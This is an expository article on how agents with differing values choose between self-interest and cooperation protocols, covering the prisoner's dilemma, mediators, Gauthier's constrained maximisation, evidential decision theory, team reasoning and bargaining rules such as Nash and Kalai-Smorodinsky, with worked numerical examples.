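# How agents with different values choose between self-interest and cooperation protocols

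## What does it mean for agents to choose a protocol?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, a protocol is a procedure that turns the values, messages or commitments of several agents into actions. A treaty is a protocol in this sense, and so is a navigation service that drivers let choose their routes. Agents with different values can often all do better by following a protocol than by pursuing their own goals separately, but they may fail to adopt one or disagree about which to adopt. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models of this choice, using a small shared vocabulary that comes mostly from ordinary game theory.

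### Agents, utility and self-interest

An agent is a decision-maker with preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as examples, and an AI system can also qualify. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. In an "ordinal" utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning 3, 2 and 1 to three outcomes describes the same preferences as assigning 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent then has to weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against a good chance of a decent one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct "cardinal" utility functions, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

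Even a cardinal utility function has no natural zero or unit, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. So if an outcome has a utility of 3 for one agent and 2 for another, this doesn't show that either agent is better off than the other. Comparing them requires a further assumption.

Game theorists usually describe agents as self-interested in a technical sense, meaning that each agent does whatever best serves its own utility function, taking the behaviour of the others as given. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that such an agent has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on that description. It need not want to harm anybody, and, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012) also stresses,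 it need not care only about itself. The outcome of a game may be money or, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a feeling of guilt, and the theory considers only how the players themselves evaluate it. A donor who wants only to reduce deaths from malaria is self-interested in this sense, and so is a miser.

Some theorists go further and, following the economist Paul Samuelson, treat "agents maximise their utility" as true by definition. On their view, a utility function is just whatever the agent's behaviour consistently promotes, so it already includes any generosity in that behaviour. Whether or not they are right, two altruists can have conflicting aims if one cares about malaria and the other about schools. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how altruists and other agents with different values might gain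 by each promoting some of what the others care about.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The base game is the situation before anyone adds a protocol. It consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and the utility each agent attaches to every combination of actions. The best-known base game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests cooperation among AI language models, uses the following payoffs, with agent 1's number first in each cell.

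| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One can read the numbers as an exchange in which each agent starts with 1, and an agent that cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gains 2.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives agent 1 a higher payoff in both cases, so it is a dominant action. In general, an action a strictly dominates an action b for an agent if a gives that agent a higher payoff than b against everything the others might do. An agent with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

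Most games have no dominant actions. The standard tool for analyzing these games is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. For two agents with utility functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(b, a₂) for every action b open to agent 1, and the corresponding condition holds for agent 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

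Both agents would nevertheless prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) helps both agents. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-optimal, even (3, 0), where one agent has exploited the other, so Pareto-optimality is a modest standard.

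### Adding a protocol

Now suppose the agents have access to a mediator, a trusted third party to which each can delegate its decision. Both agents know the mediator's plan in advance. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. Each agent now has three possible actions: cooperate, defect, or delegate.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
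|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In agent 1's last two rows, delegating yields the same payoff as defecting if agent 2 cooperates or defects, and a higher one if agent 2 delegates. If both delegate, they reach (2, 2), and neither gains by leaving, since a lone defector would get 1. The mediator thus makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome without changing the agents' utility functions. Cooperation is not guaranteed, however, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium: an agent gains nothing by delegating alone.

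The additions that Tewolde and colleagues study, which they call mechanisms, must leave agents free to act as they would have in the base game and may not bring in utility from outside. These conditions rule out simply forbidding defection or using outside money to pay agents not to defect.

The example has the two-level structure common to models of protocol choice. At the upper level, the agents choose which protocol, if any, to use, and at the lower level they act under it. A self-interested agent chooses by working out how well it would do under each protocol, so it can adopt a cooperation protocol without changing its values. Models differ in who acts at which level. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train AI systems and then deploy them to negotiate on their behalf. The companies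 act at the upper level by choosing the policies that then play the game.

The modeller chooses the options available to agents at the upper level, which are called the protocol set. Tewolde and colleagues allow four families of protocol: repeating the game with the same partner, giving agents a record of how new partners behaved in the past, mediation, and contracts that attach payments to actions. Other modellers include bargaining rules, which are formulas for selecting an agreement, or computer programs that act for the agents. A model's conclusions about cooperation depend on its protocol set. For example, rational agents in the prisoner's dilemma end at (1, 1) if the set is empty, but can reach (2, 2) if it includes the mediator.

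Political philosophy has a much older example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argues that people who cannot rely on each other's promises face only two general outcomes, anarchy or tyranny. He argues that sensible people choose tyranny, meaning a single undivided ruler who punishes anyone who breaks a promise. Few political theorists today accept every step of the argument. One obvious objection is that it leaves out a third option, a divided government with the power to punish, and including that option changes the comparison.

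### Bargaining problems and the disagreement point

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is clear what "cooperate" means. Stastny and colleagues observe that the social dilemmas common in machine learning research also have a single salient cooperative outcome, although individual incentives conflict with mutual benefit. They contrast such games with bargaining problems, which have several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the agents' preferences conflict.

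A simple example is the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. In one version, a joint evening of Bach is worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second, a joint evening of Stravinsky is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either. Neither is tempted to cheat and both want an agreement, but they can still fail to reach one if each holds out for a favourite. In this symmetric version, they could decide by tossing a fair coin that both can see, which would give each 2.5 on average.

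The same structure appears in less stylised settings. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) concerns two agents that each want to cut their own travel time across a network. In one example, the agents can choose between two joint plans, in which they cooperate at different locations and which favour different agents. Both agents do better under either plan than by taking their shortest paths separately, so both want to agree on a plan. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that when a surplus can be shared in more than one way, it is unclear what cooperation means.

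Measuring a surplus requires a baseline, called the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they don't cooperate. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) summarises the standard two-person model, in which two agents must agree on an alternative and get the disagreement outcome if they fail. The natural candidate for the disagreement point is (1, 1) in the prisoner's dilemma and (0, 0) in the concert game.

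The baseline is not always easy to identify. Treutlein considers two possibilities. One is the Nash equilibrium of the base game, in which each agent does what is best for itself. The other is a "threat point", for which agents choose fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining position, even if carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Treutlein also points out that in a bargaining model, either everyone accepts the agreement or everyone falls back to the disagreement point. This is sufficient for two agents, but with three or more, a subgroup might prefer to split off and cooperate by itself, which a pure bargaining model cannot represent.

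### Two agents, two sites

An example adapted from Treutlein shows the range of possible agreements. Two foundations (the agents) work in two countries (the sites). Agent 1 controls one unit of resources at site 1, and agent 2 controls one unit at site 2. Agent 1 cares only about project 1, say malaria treatment, and agent 2 only about project 2, say schools, but each values its project equally at both sites. A project's benefit at each site is the square root of the resources it receives there, so returns diminish, and quadrupling the resources only doubles the benefit.

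Let x₁ be the share of its unit that agent 1 keeps for project 1, and x₂ the share that agent 2 keeps for project 2. The utilities are then

U₁ = √x₁ + √(1 − x₂)

U₂ = √x₂ + √(1 − x₁)

Agent 1 controls only x₁, and U₁ rises with x₁ whatever agent 2 does, so keeping everything is agent 1's dominant strategy. The same is true for agent 2. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, the outcome is (1, 1).

This is wasteful. An agent that moves the first hundredth of its unit to the other's project loses about 0.005 and creates 0.1 for the other, about twenty times as much. A self-interested agent has no reason to make that gift unless something links it to a gift in return. If each agent splits its unit equally between the two projects, both get √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41.

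To find the whole Pareto frontier, think of what happens at each site as an arrow, with project 1's gain as its horizontal part and project 2's gain as its vertical part. The arrow for site 1 is (√x₁, √(1 − x₁)) and the arrow for site 2 is (√(1 − x₂), √x₂). In both arrows the squares of the two parts add up to 1, so each has length 1 and ends on a quarter circle. The utilities (U₁, U₂) are the sum of the two arrows. Two arrows of length 1 can add up to a length of at most 2, and they reach 2 exactly when they point the same way, that is, when x₁ = 1 − x₂. The Pareto frontier is therefore the arc

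U₁² + U₂² = 4, with U₁ and U₂ at least 0.

On the frontier, project 1 receives the same share of resources at both sites. If the shares differ, the two sites trade off one project's gain against the other's at different rates, and both agents can benefit by shifting resources in opposite directions until the rates match. Treutlein proves more generally that, when utilities add up across agents and the frontiers are smooth, the outcome is Pareto-optimal only if all agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

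If p is the common share that goes to project 1, then U₁ = 2√p and U₂ = 2√(1 − p). Agent 1 does at least as well as at the disagreement point (1, 1) if p ≥ 1/4, and agent 2 does so if p ≤ 3/4.

| Share for project 1 at both sites | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 40% | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 1.00 |

At each end of this range, one agent only breaks even. Everywhere in between, both strictly gain, and any move along the arc that benefits one agent makes the other worse off. Threats would not change the baseline here, because an agent that keeps everything already gives nothing to the other's project.

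The equal split stands out only because the example is symmetric. Treutlein also describes an asymmetric case. Alice has 10 units of resources and gets one unit of utility from every unit that anyone spends on her goals. Bob has 5 units, and his goals have diminishing returns, which apply separately to each agent's spending. If an agent spends r units on Bob's goals, Bob gets √(2r) from that agent's contribution, and the two contributions add up. If each agent spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice spends 2 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. If Alice spends 1.5 and Bob spends 3.5, Alice gets 12 and Bob gets about 3.46. Both agreements are Pareto-optimal and leave both agents better off than acting alone, but neither is an obvious halfway point.

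A modeller can remove this variety by shortening the list of actions. If the two foundations can only "keep everything" or "split equally", each gets 1.41 when both split and 1 when both keep. When only one splits, the keeper gets 1.71 and the splitter gets 0.71. These payoffs rank in the same order as 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the first table, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It would also be one if the modeller defined cooperation as giving project 1 60% at both sites, with payoffs of 1.55 for agent 1 and 1.26 for agent 2 when both cooperate. By including only one cooperative action, the modeller decides in advance which agreement the agents will reach if they cooperate.

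## What does a model with only two options, self-interest and cooperation, show?

The smallest set of protocols that gives agents a choice has two, and the philosopher David Gauthier studied such a set in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His agents choose between two dispositions, or settled ways of acting toward others. A "straightforward maximiser" is a self-interested agent in the game theorist's sense. A "constrained maximiser" looks for a joint strategy with a fair and nearly optimal outcome, and plays its part if it expects the others to play theirs. It acts like a straightforward maximiser if it expects to meet straightforward maximisers.

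In the prisoner's dilemma, a straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

Gauthier took his problem from Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole holds that people should make or break agreements whenever doing so benefits them. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out the two calculations that Gauthier compares. Let r be the probability that an agent's partner is a constrained maximiser. The Foole assumes that his own disposition has no effect on how others treat him. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, a straightforward maximiser would then average 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, while a constrained maximiser would average only 1 + r.

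The mistake is in the assumption. Constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate, so if they can see what the Foole is like, they defect against him. His average drops to 1, and a constrained maximiser still gets 1 + r. When dispositions are visible, the choice between them looks like this:

| | Agent 2 is a straightforward maximiser | Agent 2 is a constrained maximiser |
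|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is a straightforward maximiser** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 is a constrained maximiser** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Constrained maximisation weakly dominates straightforward maximisation, meaning that it does at least as well against every partner and better against some. However, two straightforward maximisers are still in equilibrium.

### How well must agents read each other?

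Few agents' dispositions are as easy to recognise as this argument requires. Gauthier therefore also considers "translucent" agents, whose dispositions others can judge better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser, while the straightforward maximiser recognises and exploits it. In all other cases both agents defect and get 1.

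A constrained maximiser gains 1 whenever it achieves cooperation and loses 1 whenever a partner exploits it, so it averages 1 + rp − (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 from each successful exploitation and averages 1 + 2rq. The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

Gauthier's general condition, as Esmaeili gives it, sets the payoff for defecting alone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. With u″ for mutual cooperation and u′ for mutual defection, it reads

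p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Dividing the payoffs in the example by 3 gives u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, and the general condition reduces to the simpler one.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, constrained maximisation is the better choice only when successful recognition is more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times as likely. When the probability of recognition (p) is 0.8 and that of exploitation (q) is 0.2, more than a third of the population must already practise constrained maximisation, so the first few to adopt it would do worse than if they had not. Gauthier concludes that agents who want the benefits of cooperation should work at telling sincere partners from insincere ones.

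The formula omits the case in which a constrained maximiser misjudges another and defects while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this case and then raises a more serious objection, that Gauthier's argument arguably covers only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r results from their choices. It could be 0, since universal straightforward maximisation is an equilibrium. Gauthier's condition determines which disposition an agent should adopt in a given population, but it doesn't explain how a population of constrained maximisers would come about.

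### Adding two more dispositions

An agent may benefit from being seen as someone who will cooperate, and then benefit even more by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) raises the question of why anyone should expect a transparent player to carry out an intention if the player would benefit from ignoring it.

The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the puzzle by treating a disposition as a design, an algorithm that defines a kind of player, so the player cannot drop it later. One can then ask which designs do well against a range of others, and there is no reason to consider only two.

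The model could also include an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates with everybody, and Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator". A constrained maximiser cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator also requires that its partner would defect if the reciprocal cooperator did. It defects against a partner that would cooperate regardless, because it has nothing to gain by cooperating.

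| | Agent 2: straightforward maximiser | Agent 2: unconditional cooperator | Agent 2: constrained maximiser | Agent 2: reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: straightforward maximiser** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: unconditional cooperator** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: constrained maximiser** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1: reciprocal cooperator** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

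The reciprocal cooperator now weakly dominates every other disposition in the table, including the constrained maximiser. Those two do equally well against three of the four kinds of partner, but the reciprocal cooperator gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator, while the constrained maximiser gets 2. The mediator described earlier similarly took advantage of a partner who cooperated without delegating.

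Constrained maximisation also no longer dominates straightforward maximisation, because straightforward maximisers exploit unconditional cooperators too. If partners meet at random and can read each other perfectly, straightforward maximisers do better than constrained maximisers whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber constrained maximisers and reciprocal cooperators combined.

This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to show that self-interested agents have reason to adopt something like morality. In the larger table, an agent does best by cooperating with partners who can retaliate and exploiting those who never would. Unconditional cooperators also exist in practice. *Choosing to Cooperate* (2020), a paper on cooperation in groups, cites experiments in which about half the participants cooperated if others did and a quarter were free riders. The remaining quarter followed a mix of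 strategies, and some of them cooperated unconditionally.

The reciprocal cooperator's success also depends on which dispositions are on the list. A fifth disposition could cooperate with constrained maximisers but defect against any agent that would exploit an unconditional cooperator. Against it, a constrained maximiser would get 2 and a reciprocal cooperator would get 1, so neither would dominate the other any longer.

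The table also omits a technical difficulty. When two constrained maximisers meet, each cooperates if the other would, so both cooperating and both defecting are consistent outcomes. Some pairs of rules have no consistent outcome, such as "do the same as the other" and "do the opposite of the other". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson avoided the problem by writing computer programs that approximate the two conditional dispositions and cooperate with copies of themselves, though they cannot play coherently against every possible program.

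Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, used evolutionary simulations to study competition between different kinds of reciprocators. The agents played a variety of games, and their preferences depended on how altruistic their opponents seemed. Other researchers had shown that many forms of reciprocity can survive evolutionary pressure, and had conjectured that fewer would survive in competition with one another. Danielson found that reciprocity was necessary for optimal cooperation but not sufficient. Some populations raced to the "moral high ground", some cycled unstably through different preferences, and some formed hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited others. Danielson expects interaction built on reciprocity to be complex, non-optimal and resistant to change. His simulations count against the hope that natural selection among cooperative dispositions would settle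 on one efficient form of cooperation.

### When one's own choice is evidence

So far, an agent has had reason to cooperate only because others could see what kind of agent it was. Another argument for cooperating applies even when others can't see this. If two agents think alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one cooperates, and P(C|D) the probability that the other cooperates given that this one defects. An agent that cooperates expects 2 × P(C|C). An agent that defects expects 3 × P(C|D) + 1 × [1 − P(C|D)], which is 1 + 2 × P(C|D). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if

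P(C|C) − P(C|D) > 0.5.

If the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 when an agent cooperates and 0.2 when it defects, cooperating yields 1.6 on average and defecting yields 1.4. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, cooperating yields 1.4 and defecting yields 1.6. An exact replica always makes the same choice, so the probabilities are 1 and 0, and cooperating yields 2 while defecting yields 1. Cooperating is better when the difference between the two probabilities is more than 0.5. This threshold depends on the payoffs: an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If it raised the other's by 10, a difference of just over 0.1 would be enough.

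This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theorists reject it because they think agents should consider only what their actions cause, and an agent's choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma doesn't affect the other agent's choice. They therefore replace both conditional probabilities with a single probability, P(C), that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2 × P(C) and defecting 1 + 2 × P(C), so defecting is always better by 1.

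A defender of cooperation can reply that this calculation gives weight to outcomes that will not occur, because replicas always make the same choice. Replicas that cooperate get 2 each and replicas that defect get 1 each, so an agent that expects to face its replica should expect to do better by cooperating. The causal theorist accepts these figures but denies that they settle the matter, because the agent's choice does not affect the other's, and defecting gets the agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the other chooses.

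Philosophers have had the same argument about Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or can also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, but players who take only the closed box can expect to end up richer. David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, so conflicts between causal and evidential reasoning need not be rare or far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed defenders, despite increasingly sophisticated formal work. It also mentions experiments where real twins cooperated more often than strangers did,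 but nothing suggests that they reasoned this way.

The dispute disappears if the partner can detect a decision to defect and respond to it. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models players who believe that others may notice if they switch strategies, perhaps because they look guilty. Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability b. If the agent switches to defection, the partner notices and also defects with probability a. Cooperating yields 2b and switching yields 1 + 2b(1 − a), so cooperating is better if ab > 0.5. This is the same condition as before, since ab is how much defecting lowers the chance that the partner cooperates. But here the agent's switch causes the change, so a causal decision theorist can also cooperate. Capraro and Halpern find that this assumption reproduces many regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and several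 other games.

### Reciprocity, correlation and kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separates three reasons for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two civilisations that see each other once through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each civilisation picks one person to play. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of death, and a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other. As in the payoffs above, cooperating helps the other player twice as much as it harms the cooperator.

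The simplest reason to cooperate is kindness. Let K be the weight a player puts on the other's survival relative to its own. Cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, so kindness alone makes it worthwhile if K exceeds 0.5. Such a player no longer faces a true prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is its dominant action. For example, suppose K = 0.6 and the numbers in the payoff table are each agent's personal benefit. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3.2 and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.6.

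Correlation, C, is the part of P(C|C) − P(C|D) that comes from similarity between the players' ways of deciding. Christiano thinks that between strangers from different civilisations it is probably not zero, but that it may be extremely small and is very hard to estimate.

Reciprocity, R, is the part that comes from prediction. Suppose the other player cooperates exactly when it predicts that its partner will. If its predictions are right 80% of the time, whichever choice the partner makes, R is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and cooperation is the better choice. If they are right 70% of the time, R is only 0.4. If only half of players follow this policy and the rest ignore their predictions, R is at most 0.5, even with perfect prediction.

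Christiano adds the three together: a player should cooperate if

R + C + K > 0.5.

With K = 0.2, C = 0.1 and R = 0.3, no single reason is strong enough, but the total of 0.6 is. This total is slightly too high, because a kind player also cares about what the other player loses by cooperating. Including that loss lowers the total to 0.56.

Correlation and reciprocity may not be sharply distinct. People may have inherited a tendency to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons, and such a tendency contains a rough prediction of how others behave. This overlap makes it harder to estimate R and C separately, but the evidential condition depends only on their sum.

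The distinction matters more to a causal decision theorist, who can count kindness but not correlation. For this agent, reciprocity counts only in the unusual case where the other player predicts the agent by simulating it so faithfully that the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Correlation can matter much more to evidential reasoners who care about distant events if the universe is very large, because one choice is then evidence about a great many others.

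### "What should we do?"

All of these arguments start with an individual asking what it should do. The economist Michael Bacharach developed a theory of "team reasoning", in which players ask what they should do together. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does its part.

Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* illustrates the difference with two footballers on the same team. One is about to pass and the other to run, and each must choose left or right without communicating. The chance of a goal is 10% if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and zero if they choose differently.

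Standard game theory cannot quite show that both players should choose right, though almost anyone would say they should. Each player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other, so both choosing right and both choosing left are Nash equilibria. Making the players kinder would not help, because they already want exactly the same thing. A team reasoner chooses right because the best outcome for the two players together is for both to choose right.

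Team reasoning also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since (2, 2) is better for the pair than (1, 1) and has a higher total than either outcome where only one player cooperates. It leaves each player's utility function unchanged but has the players maximise as a pair, whereas in Christiano's account kindness changes what a player wants.

Theorists disagree about how to protect an agent that reasons as part of a team when the others don't. On Sugden's account, people team reason only when they have assurance that the rest of the team will cooperate. Bacharach's "circumspect" team reasoners start with some trust and withdraw it if the others don't respond.

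*Choosing to Cooperate* tests a version of Bacharach's idea in a simulated public goods game with 100 players. In each round, every player contributes 1 or nothing to a common pot. The simulation triples the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.03 from its own contribution of 1, but each player has a net gain of 2 if all contribute. Some players start as team reasoners, who contribute with probability 1, and the rest as individualists, who contribute with probability 0. After each round, all players move their probabilities towards the share of other players who contributed. A "recency bias" between 0.1 and 1 sets how far they move. The study ran each of 90 combinations of recency bias and initial team composition 50 times.

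Team reasoners rarely turned to defection when they were in the majority. When they were in the minority, they adapted fairly quickly and ended up noticeably poorer than the individualists only if the recency bias was 0.3 or less. Average wealth after 500 rounds rose almost linearly with the initial proportion of team reasoners. Inequality was greater and lasted longer in teams with few team reasoners. The public good collapsed only when team reasoners were scarce and players adjusted quickly.

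*Choosing to Cooperate* presents these results as a possible explanation for why 50% to 70% of choices in experiments are cooperative. The support is weaker than it looks, because the results depend largely on the updating rule. When all players move towards the observed share of contributors, the expected rate of cooperation stays where it started. A team that begins with 60% team reasoners has an expected rate of 60% in every later round, although single runs can drift towards everyone contributing or no one contributing. The so-called individualists follow the same rule, so they learn to contribute in a cooperative team. A few players who never contributed, whatever the others did, would steadily lower the rate. The simulation does show that circumspect team reasoners needn't remain victims for long, but it doesn't explain how the initial cooperation arose.

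Sugden argues that Gauthier's constrained maximisation is a kind of team reasoning, because a constrained maximiser also starts with a joint strategy and asks what part it should play. Gauthier applied the idea only to games like the prisoner's dilemma and held that conventional individual reasoning could handle games like the footballers', but Sugden would apply it to both.

In either form, the reasoning needs a single best joint plan. The footballers have one, and so do the players of a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Two concert-goers who ask "What should we do?" find two answers: go to Bach together or go to Stravinsky together. Gauthier saw that willingness to cooperate isn't enough in such cases. As Esmaeili explains, he distinguished "broadly compliant" agents, who accept any joint plan that leaves them better off than no cooperation, from "narrowly compliant" ones, who insist on a plan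 that is nearly optimal and fair. Others can exploit broadly compliant agents by offering them next to nothing. In the two-site example, a broadly compliant agent 2 would agree to give 74% of all resources to agent 1's project, because its own utility would rise from 1 to 1.02. Gauthier therefore recommends narrow compliance. This protects an agent from such offers, but the agent needs a standard of fairness, and its partner may have a different one.

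## What happens when both agents want to cooperate but by different rules?

Economists have turned several standards of fairness into bargaining rules, which are formulas for selecting an agreement. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. John Harsanyi defended a utilitarian rule in 1955, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky offered an alternative to Nash's in 1975, and Kalai proposed an egalitarian rule in 1977.

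Let U₁ and U₂ be the agents' utilities under an agreement, d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point, and m₁ and m₂ the most each could get under any available agreement.

| Rule | Agreement it selects |
|---|---|
| Nash | The one with the largest product (U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal one where (U₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (U₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian | The Pareto-optimal one where the smaller of U₁ − d₁ and U₂ − d₂ is largest |
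| Utilitarian | The one with the largest sum U₁ + U₂ |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain. The egalitarian rule gives them the same absolute gain where possible. The utilitarian rule does not use the disagreement point.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows by example that the choice of rule matters even when two agents are only dividing a pie. One agent values a share x at x. The other is risk-averse and values the remaining share at √(1 − x), and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the first agent two-thirds of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires x = √(1 − x), so the first agent gets about 62%. The egalitarian rule gives the same answer here because the whole pie is worth 1 to each agent. The utilitarian rule would give the first agent 75%.

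### What each rule satisfies and breaks

Theorists usually defend a bargaining rule by the axioms, or general conditions, it satisfies. All four rules are Pareto-optimal. They are also impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the agreement. They differ on the remaining axioms, which Stastny and colleagues and Treutlein describe. The table applies to two agents who can agree on lotteries between outcomes as well as on single outcomes.

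| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent does worse than at the disagreement point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing the units of one agent's utility changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing options that the rule did not select changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better options never hurt an agent | No | In part | Yes | No |

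Economists call the third condition independence of irrelevant alternatives and the fourth monotonicity. To see how the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ on them, suppose that disagreement is worth 0 to both agents, and that they can agree on (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery among these. Both rules select (0.75, 0.75). Then an option worth (1, 0.7) is added. The Nash rule switches to it because the product of the two payoffs is larger, so agent 2's payoff falls even though the pair can achieve more. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to about (0.77, 0.77), and both agents gain.

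Next, suppose a law caps agent 2's utility at 0.8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.77, 0.77) to about (0.91, 0.73), even though the first agreement is still available, because the cap lowers agent 2's maximum possible utility. The Nash solution stays at (1, 0.7).

Agent 1 would lose about 0.14 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if the cap were lifted again, even though lifting it only adds options. Stastny and colleagues say this rule is fully monotonic, but the version in Treutlein's report is narrower. If new options raise the most that one agent could get and leave the other's maximum unchanged, the agent whose maximum rises does not lose, but the other may.

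### The same agents in different units

In the two-site example, where two foundations divide their resources between two projects, all four rules select the equal split, and each agent gets 1.41. If agent 2 states its utility in units half as large, all its numbers double. Its preferences don't change, but the disagreement point becomes 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2.

When agent 2's utilities are doubled, the Nash rule maximises (U₁ − 1)(2U₂ − 2), where U₂ is agent 2's utility in the original units. This is twice the old product, so the same agreement maximises it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects the same agreement as before, because the doubling cancels out of agent 2's fraction.

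The utilitarian rule now maximises U₁ + 2U₂. On the Pareto frontier U₁² + U₂² = 4, this sum is largest when U₂ is twice U₁, which gives U₁ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and U₂ = 4/√5 ≈ 1.79. Agent 1 therefore gets less than the 1 it would have got by ignoring agent 2.

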